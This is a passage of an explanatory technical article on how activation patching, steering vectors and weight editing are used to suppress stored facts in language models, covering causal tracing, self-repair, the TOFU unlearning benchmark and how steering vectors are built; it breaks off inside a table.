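# Activation patching and steering vectors for suppressing stored facts in language models

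## What do activation patching, steering vectors and weight editing change in a model?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which sets the values of the billions of numbers inside it, called weights or parameters. The model learns facts as well as grammar during training. Even a fairly small model will continue the prompt "The Space Needle is located in" with "Seattle", although the city isn't mentioned in the prompt.

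Sometimes the people who run a model want it to stop producing a stored fact. They can edit the model's weights, or they can leave the weights alone and change its activations, the numbers that pass through the model while it processes a prompt. Activation patching and steering vectors both change activations. Patching comes from interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, while steering grew out of attempts to control the topic and tone of what models write. Neither was originally meant to make models forget, and it is unclear whether they remove a fact from a model or only keep it out of the answers.

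People want to suppress facts in language models for several reasons. Privacy was the first to appear in the research literature. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data, though this is still debated. Copyright owners object when a model reproduces their work. Some knowledge is hazardous, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Some facts also go out of date, so a model trained before an election will keep naming the previous office-holder.

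Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that these aims differ. A deletion request concerns how someone's data changed the model's parameters, and may have nothing to do with what the model later writes. A complaint about generated pictures of Spiderman concerns outputs, and a model trained on no copyrighted Spiderman images might still produce something that looks like him. When a fact is out of date, people mostly want the model to give the new answer.

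### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. This vector is the token's first hidden state. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used in much of the early research on this topic, each vector holds 1,600 numbers.

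Every layer then updates the hidden states with two components, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the token "in" can receive information from the position of "Needle". The feed-forward network handles each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of key-value memory. Its first matrix holds patterns (keys), and the more strongly a hidden state matches a pattern, the more of an associated vector (a value) the second matrix adds.

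Both components add to the hidden state; they don't overwrite it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward network. The running sum at a position is the residual stream. It is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, a property that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out as a formal proposition. This is what makes activations worth tampering with. Change the residual stream at one point, and every later computation that draws on that point works from the changed value. The effect has limits, though. If attention has already copied the relevant information to another position, a change at the original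 position comes too late.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. "Seattle" gets the highest probability, and the program appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A model stores the fact if it supplies the object from the subject and relation alone. If the prompt had already mentioned Seattle, the model could copy the answer without having stored the fact. The weights contain no single entry for the fact that someone could find and delete, as in a database. But using a patching method called causal tracing, Meng and colleagues found that feed-forward networks in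 the middle layers play a large part in recalling facts. Wherever exactly the fact is stored, it persists in the weights between runs, while hidden states last only for the run that produces them.

### Three ways to interfere

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a procedure that is easy to apply to the Space Needle example. A researcher first runs a prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Colosseum is located in", and saves the hidden state at one layer, at the last token of "Colosseum". This is the donor run. In the recipient run, the researcher uses the Space Needle prompt and, at the same layer, replaces the state at the last token of "Space Needle" with the saved one. After the remaining layers finish, the researcher compares the probabilities of "Rome" and "Seattle" with those from an unpatched run of the Space Needle prompt.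 If "Rome" rises and "Seattle" falls, the patched state carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

The choice of donor determines what the experiment can reveal. An Italian prompt about the same landmark would help find where the model represents the language of the text, but not where it stores the fact. Putting a state from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original state was *necessary* for the answer, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising puts a state from the normal run into the altered one to test whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Blocking a fact is a form of noising. Cruder versions need no donor prompt and overwrite the state with zeros or with an average over many texts. The donor can also be a different model running the same prompt, which makes patching useful for comparing a model before and after an attempt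 to make it forget.

A patch lasts for one run. Enter the prompt again without it, and the model answers "Seattle".

A steering vector is a direction that someone computes in advance and then applies to any number of runs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made theirs from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They recorded the activations of both at one layer, took the difference $v = h_+ - h_-$, and added a multiple of it to the hidden states of whatever prompt came next:

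$$h' = h + c\,v$$

With the love vector added, the model responded to a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. The coefficient $c$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the property. A third option is to project the direction out. If $v$ has length one, $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ leaves the hidden state with no component along $v$. Suppressing the Space Needle fact would require a direction that represents the landmark's link to Seattle and little else. Using a vector that represents Seattle in general would also damage answers about the city's weather.

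Patching replaces all 1,600 numbers in a state, including any other information they encoded. Steering shifts the state along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged, but its results depend more on the settings. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies that found that steering is fragile and highly sensitive to strength, and that a fixed coefficient often gives poor results across varied inputs.

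Weight editing changes the model itself, so the edit works without any intervention while the model runs and is present in every copy of the edited model. Meng and colleagues built a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one matrix in one middle feed-forward layer. In their example, they change the Space Needle's location to Paris by altering the matrix so that the pattern for "Space Needle" retrieves a vector that leads to "Paris". Hidden states also change because they pass through the altered matrix.

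| Tool | What it changes | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One or a few hidden states, replaced outright | One run | Run the prompt again |
| Steering vector | Hidden states at chosen layers, shifted along a direction | Every run while it is on | Switch it off |
| Weight editing | One or a few weight matrices | Permanently | Reload the original weights |

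### Unlearning and the retain-only model

Talk of making a model forget needs some standard for success, and the usual one comes from the field of machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it formally. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part whose influence has to go. Everything else is the retain set, $R = D \setminus F$. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on $D$ and returns a new model $\Theta'$. Unlearning is exact if

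$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where $\Theta_R$ is a model trained on $R$ alone, the retain-only model. The $\mathcal{L}$ stands for a probability distribution over possible models. It is there because training involves chance: two runs on identical data end with different weights, so it would be unreasonable to demand a match with one particular model. Exact unlearning is rarely feasible at scale, and most work settles for an approximate version, in which some measure of distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance $\tau$.

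This standard defines forgetting by the data removed, not by the fact. Suppose the forget set is a single encyclopedia article about the Space Needle. Asked where the tower stands, a retain-only model would still answer "Seattle", because many other pages mention its location, and so would a model that had unlearned the article perfectly. Making a model forget the fact itself requires someone to decide which related statements it must also forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. No dataset can settle that question. They conclude that most attempts to suppress knowledge in language models are not unlearning and need another name. That is a fair point about vocabulary, but the retain-only model is still the best standard available when researchers know exactly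 which documents taught the model a fact.

### TOFU and Forget Quality

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. No text on the web mentions these people, so a model can only learn about them from the benchmark's own data. Fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training) on all 200 profiles raised the ROUGE score of Meta's Llama-2-7B, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the fictional authors. Producing the retain-only model takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning a fresh copy on the remaining authors. This wouldn't work for a fact about Seattle, which the fresh copy could already have learned from web text. According to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), TOFU has become the de facto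 testbed for unlearning in language models.

One of its questions concerns the genre in which the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes. The correct answer is historical fiction. Counting right and wrong replies would miss a model that has merely learned to avoid the phrase, so Maini and colleagues compare probabilities. They take a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$ and five wrong answers in the same style (one has Montenegro writing romance), and compute the Truth Ratio:

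$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the wrong answers average 0.2 after that correction and the right one gets 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model still favours the right answer. A model that had never been trained on text about Montenegro would tend to give the different genres more similar probabilities, so its ratio would tend to be higher.

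Forget Quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares two sets of these ratios, one from the model being tested and one from the retain-only model, over every question in the forget set. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Higher values are better. Maini and colleagues got about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ when they compared a model trained on everything with the retain-only model on the 20-author forget set. Two different models trained on the same authors and tested on the same questions gave 0.90.

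The four baseline methods in the original study, all of which retrain the weights, did badly. On the 2-author set, none reached 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. On the larger sets, the methods that scored well badly damaged the model's usefulness for other purposes.

A high Forget Quality p-value means that the test failed to find a difference, which is weaker than showing there is none, especially with 2 authors and only 40 questions. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports that Forget Quality is highly sensitive to the choice of reference answers. Yoon and colleagues add that some later studies use TOFU's questions but drop the retain-only comparison and count failures to answer, so a model that refuses everything looks successful. Forget Quality also uses only output probabilities, so a steered model could score well with all its weights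 unchanged.

### Withheld, blocked or removed

Three quite different things can lie behind a model's failure to answer "Seattle".

The failure may be a **withheld answer**, meaning that the model still computes the fact internally but does not state it. To check, a researcher has to examine the hidden states from the run in which the model fails to answer. The quick method is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last, and shows which token it favours. If "Seattle" appears in a middle layer, the model computed the answer. If it doesn't appear, the information may still be present. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, examined a model trained to reply "I don't know" to TOFU questions, using an example whose answer was "historical fiction". The logit lens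 suggested that the phrase had vanished from the middle layers, but when they patched those same hidden states into the original model, it could still predict the phrase with only a modest loss. The training had changed the information into a form that the lens could not read.

**Blocked recall** is a stronger result, in which the model's computation no longer produces the fact, though the weights still hold it. Neither the lens nor a patch into a capable recipient recovers "Seattle" from the suppressed run, but the answer returns once the intervention stops. The same tool can block recall or merely withhold the answer, depending on where it acts. A vector that lowers the score of "Seattle" at the last layer acts after the model has retrieved the fact, so it only withholds the answer. An early enough change at the subject's position might prevent the retrieval.

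The third outcome is a **removed association**, meaning that the fact is no easier to recover from the model than from a retain-only model. Any model can learn that the Space Needle is in Seattle if someone trains it on the sentence, so the test is whether the suppressed model learns it faster, or from weaker hints, than the retain-only model does. Changing the weights does not guarantee this outcome. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used an attack designed to bring out hidden knowledge. For facts from the model's main training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested, when the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where most methods left the supposedly deleted information recoverable from the middle layers.

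Patching and steering cannot reach the third outcome because they leave the weights unchanged. The weights still hold the fact, and the model will produce it on any run without the intervention. At most, these methods can block recall. Yoon and colleagues go further and say that interventions at run time function as external filters, which seems slightly too harsh for steering. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, distinguishes suppression that acts on the input, on the hidden state and on the output scores. Only a method that acts before the model has retrieved the fact has a chance of stopping the retrieval, and an output filter acts too late to do so.

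Steering works only while the vector is applied, so its reliability depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can apply the vector for every customer, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the vector.

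## Where is a fact recalled, and can patching stop the recall?

An intervention that blocks recall has to act before the model retrieves the fact, so it helps to know where in the model that happens. Most current ideas about this go back to causal tracing, the patching method that Meng and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL before they built ROME.

### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing runs one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", three times. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".

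In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then runs the rest of the model as usual. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in a sample of text. This removes most of the information about the landmark, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.

The third run uses the same noise, but the researcher restores the state saved from the clean run at one token position and one layer. The remaining layers then run normally. If the model answers "Seattle" again, that one state carried enough information to bring the answer back, even though the rest of the subject was still garbled.

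Two differences summarise the result. Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for the run with the clean state restored at token $i$ and layer $l$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that loss restoring one state recovers. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows which states recover the most.

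Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct object had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted one, and they reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The average effects were strongest in two places.

| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One whole hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 of 48 | 8.7 |
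| Feed-forward outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

Strong effects at the end of the prompt are expected, because the model produces its prediction from that position. The new finding was the strong effect at an earlier site, the last token of the subject. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward network did almost nothing, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers. The table therefore gives results for runs of ten networks.

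To separate the effect of the feed-forward networks from that of the states they work on, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward outputs at the subject position at their corrupted values and again restored clean states. States from the lowest layers now had no effect, while states from higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention produced no such change. So a clean early state seems to help because of what the middle feed-forward networks compute from it. Meng and colleagues proposed that these networks take the subject as input and add stored facts about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

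These are averages from a small model released in 2019, and individual facts differ from them. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the token "Mitsubishi" was decisive and "Electric" hardly mattered. The best layer also varies with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 12 when the prompt asked which city you can find it in. A third wording, about the most iconic structure, gave layer 20.

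Later work has mostly confirmed the broad picture. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and Llama models matched the original account, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the feed-forward networks did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the early and late sites in all four models it examined, including diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. Recall was more spread out in the diffusion models.

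### Turning the patch round

Causal tracing is a form of denoising, whereas blocking a fact requires noising. The replacement values can come from a matched prompt, an average, zeros or unrelated prompts. Researchers often call the last method resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a matched prompt over averages and zeros, partly because it tends to keep the model's states closer to normal. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, so a state of zeros may be very different from what the later layers normally receive.

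The places where restoring a state brings back "Seattle" are often not the places where overwriting it removes "Seattle". Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two toy circuits. In the first, component C outputs the answer if either A or B supplies it. Restoring A is enough to recover the answer, so A looks important in a causal trace, but overwriting A in a healthy run does nothing because B still supplies the answer. In the second, C needs both A and B, so restoring A alone does nothing and overwriting it stops the answer. Tracing is therefore good at finding the parts of a redundant system, but blocking any one of those parts is unlikely to stop the recall.

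Choe and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in the Qwen-based models. Restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but resetting those outputs to their corrupted values in a run with a restored state barely reduced the recovery. They then zeroed everything that either attention or the feed-forward networks added at the last subject token across five consecutive layers. To measure the effect, they counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. By this measure, early attention again contributed more than the feed-forward networks.

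Blocking recall works very well when a fact is stored in one place. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes an unusual architecture that rereads a shared memory at every step of its computation. Unlike an ordinary transformer, it holds each fact mostly in one part of that memory, called an expert. Suppressing the right expert at every step cut recall to a mean of 0.169 over five trained models. Suppressing a wrong expert left recall at 1.000, and suppressing random experts left it at 0.988. Suppressing the right expert only at the first step left recall between 0.380 and 0.939, because later steps read the fact again.

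The choice of replacement value matters as well. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the usual replacements on one scale. They take a pair of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true, and record a neuron's activation on each, $a(x)$ and $a(x')$. With midpoint $m = \frac{1}{2}(a(x) + a(x'))$ and contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, replacing the activation with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

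$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of $+1$ is the normal run, $0$ removes the difference between the two prompts, and $-1$ swaps one prompt's activation for the other's. If a neuron has activation 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -2$, and setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda = -3$. This inverts the signal at three times its normal strength, when the researcher meant to delete it. With other activations, zero could be near the midpoint or leave the signal partly intact. A patch of zeros or averages that seems to suppress a fact may therefore change the activations considerably more than removing the signal would.

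### Why later layers compensate

When a researcher replaces the output of a component that pushes strongly towards the right answer, that answer often loses less support than expected, because later components change what they add and partly compensate. This is usually called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers respond to a change in an earlier one during factual recall. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of factual statements. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward network with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time. They then compared the component's direct effect, which is what it adds itself to the logit of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which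 is how far that logit falls once all later layers have responded to the change.

Without compensation, the logit should have fallen by at least the direct effect. In the middle layers it fell by much less, because later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Part of this response came from attention. In the examples shown, layer 20 added more towards the answer after the output of an earlier attention layer was replaced. The rest came from late feed-forward networks, which normally suppress the leading answer and did so less once it was weaker. At layer 23 of 32, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. It was rarely complete, so blocking still had some effect.

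Repair is less regular for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens in most of their experiments. They found that repair was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to rescaling. A transformer divides its final hidden state by a measure of the state's size before computing logits. Removing a head tends to make the state smaller, so the division amplifies what remains, including other contributions to the right answer.

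Rushing and Nanda doubted that one mechanism could explain the rest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that one can. In their account, certain later neurons oppose the main signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, and removing the signal removes their opposition. They tested this by asking four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, whether statements were true, and varying the dose applied to the one or two neurons that mattered most. Those few neurons carried 53 to 57% of the models' preference for the right verdict. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line between doses of $-1$ and $+1$:

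$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning it works against the signal. Of the 81 later components that could be tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma lowered the verdict by 2.1 units in the normal run and raised it by 3.9 when the signal was strongly inverted. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between, with an error of about 9% of each component's range.

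I find this account more plausible than one in which spare components switch on in response to damage. Under this account, self-repair is partly predictable, so a stronger intervention might offset it. But judging whether a statement is true is a different task from producing "Seattle", and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

The findings above concern the end of the prompt, where the model reads the fact out. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found redundancy at the subject's position too, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the state at Merkel's name and still get "German". They then tried skipping layers before that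 point by passing the state from one layer straight to a higher one and filling the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The model needed the skipped layers if its answer changed to "English", but not if it still answered "German".

For most facts, the necessary layers were few and not adjacent. When Hochman and colleagues continued the search past its normal stopping point, they usually found at least one other set of layers that could also produce the answer, deeper and longer than the first. Patching a few layers may therefore leave another route to the answer, although the search shows only that such routes can work, and a model might not use them after any particular patch. Patching Merkel's name at every layer with states from the Gates prompt would block every route, but it would amount to asking about Bill Gates, so the model would also lose everything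 else it could have said about Merkel.

### How the corruption and the metric change the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. They corrupted each prompt by replacing its subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. They built 145 pairs of prompts and restored the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time.

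The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with a replaced subject. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Restoring several layers together also gave sharper peaks than restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects.

Noise may exaggerate the peak because it gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in another task, in which GPT-2 small must identify which of two people received an object. One attention head that helps on normal prompts appeared to hurt performance under noise, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer without any restoration. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces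 the subject with a constant chosen by optimisation instead of using random noise.

Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the results obtained with noise, and replacing the subject gave sharper peaks in some arithmetic tasks. But replacement is the more relevant comparison for blocking recall, since a patch from another prompt does much the same thing. A faint peak means that no narrow band of layers is obviously the right target.

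The choice of metric can also obscure the effect of some components. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run 1. Once corruption has pushed the probability of "Paris" close to zero, a component that pushes it down further barely changes the probability, but its effect still shows in the logit difference. Such components matter for suppressing a fact, because patching them out could make the fact *easier* to recall.

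### Does the map show where to intervene?

ROME uses causal tracing to justify editing a middle layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, edited the fact at those layers, and recorded how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

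If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work better at layers where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was near zero. When Hase and colleagues fitted regressions to predict edit success, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

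ROME alone is a weak test of whether tracing helps editing, because its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of its true object. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average. Although this left much of the variance unexplained, tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points.

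This refutes the inference that a fact should be edited at layer 18 because its trace peaks there, at least for the models and methods they tested. Causal tracing could still be a correct account of where information travels during a run. The last subject token still matters, since ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hochman and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit succeeds by disrupting a step the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored.

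Hase and colleagues changed weights, using short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters. They did not test whether a trace predicts the best place for a temporary patch to block recall. Given the redundancy described above, it would be unwise to assume that it does.

### A recipient that never learned the fact

In causal tracing, the donor and recipient are runs of the same model, so the recipient's weights hold the fact. This limits what a successful patch can prove. If restoring a state brings back "Seattle", the output is the same whether the state already contained the answer or only identified the Space Needle, leaving the later layers to retrieve the city from their own weights.

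In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by using a retain-only model as the recipient, a procedure they call hijacking. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors, and another, the retain-only model, on all but the ten in the 5% forget set.

For each token of each answer in the forget set, they gave both models the question and the answer up to that point. They then copied a single vector, the first model's hidden state at the final position after some layer, into the retain-only model at the same layer and position, and let the retain-only model finish.

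On its own, the retain-only model predicted the right token 61% of the time, because many tokens in an answer follow from grammar or from words already in the question. With the grafted state, it was right 100% of the time. The 39-point gain must have come from the grafted state, since the model's later layers had never learned those facts.

A graft at the very last layer would be expected to work, because by then the state is essentially a finished prediction. The more informative result is how early the grafts began to succeed. Kim and colleagues defined a boundary for each token $t$ in context $x$:

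$$\ell^\star(x) = \min\Big\{\ell : \arg\max_v \big[\tilde M_{k+1:L}(h_k(x))\big]_v = t \ \text{ for all } k \ge \ell \Big\}$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the donor's state after layer $k$, and $\tilde M_{k+1:L}$ denotes the retain-only model's remaining layers, which turn that state into a score for each token $v$. The boundary is the earliest layer where the graft works and also works at every later layer, so that a chance success at an early layer doesn't count.

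Kim and colleagues call the computation before this boundary "formation" and the computation after it "readout". During formation, the model links the question to the answer. During readout, the remaining layers convert an answer already in the hidden state into a prediction, which a model that never learned the fact can do equally well. An intervention after the boundary is therefore too late to block recall and can only keep the model from outputting the answer.

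The boundary varied widely among the tokens that the retain-only model could not predict alone. Any method that acts at one fixed layer will therefore act too late for some inputs, after formation has finished. Kim and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that picks a layer for each input.

The experiment grafts states at the final position, so it detects when the answer has arrived there, but the model may have retrieved it earlier at the subject's tokens. The experiment also covers only invented facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning, which the model may store differently from facts learned in its main training. Finally, it requires a retain-only model, and nobody has one for a fact such as the location of the Space Needle.

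### A donor run for every question

Patching could, in principle, block facts in a working system. For each question, the system would have to recognise the subject, find its tokens and write a donor prompt about something else that lines up with the original token by token. It would then run the model on the donor prompt, save the states and patch them in while running the real question. This takes at least one extra run per question. If the model repeats the subject's name while writing a long answer, the new mention needs a patch as well.

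Even a successful patch can introduce a false answer. A state from the Colosseum prompt contains information about the Colosseum, so the model may well answer that the Space Needle is in Rome. Replacing the state with an average or with zeros avoids this, but nobody has calibrated the size of that change.

These drawbacks matter much less in an experiment, where a researcher chooses the prompts in advance and wants to know what a particular state contains. Researchers therefore use patching mostly as a diagnostic. A steering vector is more appealing for suppressing a fact across many different questions, because a developer can compute it once and reuse it.

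## How is a steering vector made that suppresses a fact?

Most steering vectors are the difference between two averages. To suppress the Space Needle fact, a developer writes one set of prompts that make the model recall it, such as "The Space Needle is located in", and another set that looks similar but doesn't call for the fact. The developer runs the model on all of them and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token position. Averaging each set and subtracting gives the vector:

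$$v^{(l)} = \bar h_f^{(l)} - \bar h_r^{(l)}, \qquad \bar h_f^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|P_f|}\sum_{x \in P_f} h_t^{(l)}(x)$$

Here $P_f$ is the set of prompts that recall the fact, and $h_t^{(l)}(x)$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$ on prompt $x$. The retain mean $\bar h_r^{(l)}$ is the same average over the contrasting prompts. Averaging cancels much of the variation within each set, so the difference between the means consists mostly of what separates the two sets. Turner and colleagues computed their love-minus-hate vector the same way, with one prompt in each set.

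When the model runs on a new question, the developer subtracts a multiple of the vector at the same layer, with $c$ again setting the strength:

$$h_t'^{(l)} = h_t^{(l)} - c\,v^{(l)}$$

### Choosing the prompts, the layer and the position

Any unintended difference between the two sets of prompts ends up in the vector too. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They used 64 pairs of questions, differing only in whether they named something real, to build a direction for not knowing an answer. One pair asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. They made similar pairs for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, vectors from matched pairs had a larger effect on how often the model declined to answer than vectors from two unrelated datasets.

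A single fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, is harder to isolate with contrasting prompts. If the contrasting prompts name other landmarks, the difference in activations also includes everything else that sets the Space Needle apart from them, such as being a tower and being American. If they keep the Space Needle but ask when it opened, the difference represents questions about location in general, rather than the specific link between the Space Needle and Seattle.

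Methods differ in which token positions they use. Itai and colleagues used the last token of the prompt. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) averaged over all tokens for GUARD-IT, their steering method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes trying every combination of layer and position on a validation set and keeping the direction with the strongest effect.

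The best layer seems to depend on the goal. Itai and colleagues could change how often Qwen3-4B declined to answer by steering in its middle layers, but steering in early layers often produced degenerate text. GUARD-IT worked best in the first quarter of the network, at layer 8 of 32 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Turani and colleagues think this is because models encode associations about particular entities earlier than they encode broad behaviours.

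The vector's strength also needs tuning. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at various strengths. As strength increased, the intended behaviour became more pronounced up to a moderate level and then faded, while coherence fell steadily. Even at a well-chosen strength, steering can have a negligible effect on individual inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

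### Subtracting the vector or projecting it out

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the forget mean is $(3,4)$ and the retain mean is $(3,0)$. Their difference is $v = (0,4)$. Subtracting half of $v$ from a state at $(3,4)$ gives $(3,2)$. This halves the state's component along $v$ and reduces the state's length from 5 to about 3.6.

Changing a state's length can disrupt the later layers, which usually receive states of similar length. Turani and colleagues therefore stretch the state back to its original length after subtracting. In the example, $(3,2)$ becomes roughly $(4.2, 2.8)$. The stretching also increases the first component, which the vector was meant to leave unchanged.

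Projecting the direction out turns $(3,4)$ into $(3,0)$. The two operations also differ in their effect on other prompts:

| State before steering | After subtracting $\frac{1}{2}v$ | After projecting out $v$ |
|---|---|---|
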